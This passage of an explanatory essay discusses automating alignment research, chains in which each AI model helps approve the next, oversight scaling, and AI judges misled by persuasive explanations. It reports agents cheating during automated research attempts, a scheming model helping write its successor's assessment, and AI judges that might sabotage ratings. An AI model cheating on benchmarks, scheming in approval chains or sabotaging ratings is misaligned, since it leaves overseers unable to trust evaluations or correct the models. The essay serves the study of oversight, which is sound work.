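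The agents also beat 28 experienced researchers on all seven kinds of misbehaviour for which the researchers proposed ideas. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method came from about 150 attempts. A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of those 39 produced a method the paper reports as a success.

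Chen and colleagues argue that flawed human judgement is less of a worry here because a benchmark decides whether a method works. That is true of choosing between methods, but people chose the benchmarks and have to judge whether they measure the misbehaviour that matters. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. The check that the models had kept their other abilities was also coarse. The methods passed it even though instruction-following scores fell in all ten main runs, in several by about 10 points or more. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

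Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) makes a similar distinction, between empirical and conceptual research. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about empirical alignment research, because it resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Carlsmith worries more about conceptual research, because people evaluate it mainly by thinking about it, though automated empirical research might help with that too. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay is less hopeful, arguing that work on capabilities gets objective feedback but work on alignment doesn't. Companies can eventually tell from revenue whether AI has become more capable, and can try again if it hasn't. People have to judge for themselves whether AI is aligned, and their judgement may be faulty.

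### When each model helps approve the next

Chen and colleagues also tested something close to one link in the chain from Agent N to Agent N+1. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to correct an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. By the audit's measure, a weaker model can therefore do much of the work of correcting a stronger one, though whether people should trust the audit is a separate question.

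The risk of a wrong approval grows with the length of the chain. If each approval is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that ten approvals are all correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, for each approval people must establish both that the next agent isn't scheming and that they will be able to evaluate its research well enough to judge the agent after it.

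*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) studied how many steps such a chain should have. It used a mathematical model of how oversight depends on the abilities of the overseer and the system it oversees, fitted to games that include debate and Mafia, a party game about spotting liars. Shorter steps keep the two closer in ability, but the chain then needs more steps and has more chances to fail. For example, if five long steps were each right 88% of the time, the whole chain would succeed 53% of the time. Twenty shorter steps at 97% each would succeed 54% of the time, and ten steps at 95% each would succeed 60% of the time.

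If errors are correlated, a chain of ten approvals is more likely to be entirely right, because the mistakes are concentrated in fewer chains. Under the beta-binomial model used earlier for juries, the chance that all ten approvals are right rises from 60% with independent errors to 76% if the correlation is 0.2, and to 86% if it is 0.5. If the approvals are always right or wrong together, it is 95%.

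But correlation also makes the chain harder to improve or repair. Suppose developers add a second check at each step, and each check misses 5% of dangerous models. If the two checks are independent, only 0.25% get past both, but if they share the same blind spot, 5% still do. An independent review of Agent 4 might also reveal that people were wrong about Agent 3, whereas a review with the same flaw as the earlier one would support the mistake. And if Agent 3 is scheming, the 95% no longer applies, because Agent 3 will help write the assessment of Agent 4.

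Even without scheming, accuracy might not stay at 95%. If it falls by one percentage point at each step, from 95% to 86%, the chance that all ten approvals are right drops to 37%. People will know most about their accuracy on the early, weaker agents, whose misbehaviour is easiest to spot. If every assessment relies on an assumption that holds for the first five agents and fails for the sixth, people can't learn of the coming failure from getting the first five approvals right.

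### Replacing the human with an AI judge

If human judgement is the weak point, developers could hand the judging to an AI. AI judges are cheaper and often more accurate. Jain's fact-checking model did better than individual raters, and the commercial models that judged Carro's debates did better than people.

Jain and colleagues nevertheless expect people to remain necessary, partly because people may keep some abilities that AI lacks. A model that has learned to exploit an AI judge's weaknesses might not fool a person whose weaknesses are different. This supports using both, but only while people and AI make different mistakes.

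Their argument from values is stronger. People are right by definition about what they prefer. An AI might predict their preferences well, but values change, and in a completely new situation someone has to ask them. However, this doesn't require a person to judge every answer. Under Irving and Askell's standard, people can also be wrong even about their own values, if they would answer differently after reflection.

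Jain and colleagues also point out that an AI judge might scheme and sabotage the ratings. People can do this too, but institutions have long experience of guarding against dishonest people. This is a reason to keep people involved even if an AI judge is more accurate, but it is a much weaker reason if those people merely approve whatever the AI judge recommends.

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (October 2026), Cai, Wang and colleagues found that AI judges are not immune to the errors that make human judgement unreliable. They gave fourteen models an image, such as a medical scan or a chart, with a question about it, and had them judge whether a proposed answer was right. The researchers kept the answers the same and varied only the accompanying explanations.

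| What came with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.6% | 76.7% |
| Plain explanation | 70.3% | 87.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 71.4% | 88.3% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 70.1% | 87.4% |

Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, which hides the problem, as in the earlier worked example. Cai and colleagues found that the judges had become more willing to accept answers, right or wrong, with no clear change in their ability to tell the two apart. Approval from a more lenient judge is weaker evidence that an answer is right. Approval multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 1.33 without an explanation and 1.24 with a plain one.

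An explanation persuaded the judges only if it supported the particular answer. Generic text made them slightly more likely to reject the answer, and an explanation taken from another question made them much more likely to reject it. Knowing the subject did not help the judges much. On a set of easy questions, which they answered correctly 93% of the time by themselves, persuasive arguments still lowered their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

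Two of the judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, although Luna was more easily swayed on a second set of images. Telling judges to be conservative, or to answer the question themselves first, helped on average but not with every model. The judges had no opponent to criticise the explanation. Cai and colleagues didn't test human judges on the same answers, so the results don't show whether people would do better. However, Recchia's participants also became more confident in wrong answers.

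When facts can be checked, developers can choose between a person and an AI by testing both on a sample with known answers. They have no such sample for questions like whether the evidence in ten papers shows that a new agent is safe to deploy, and deciding which judge to trust is itself a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise.
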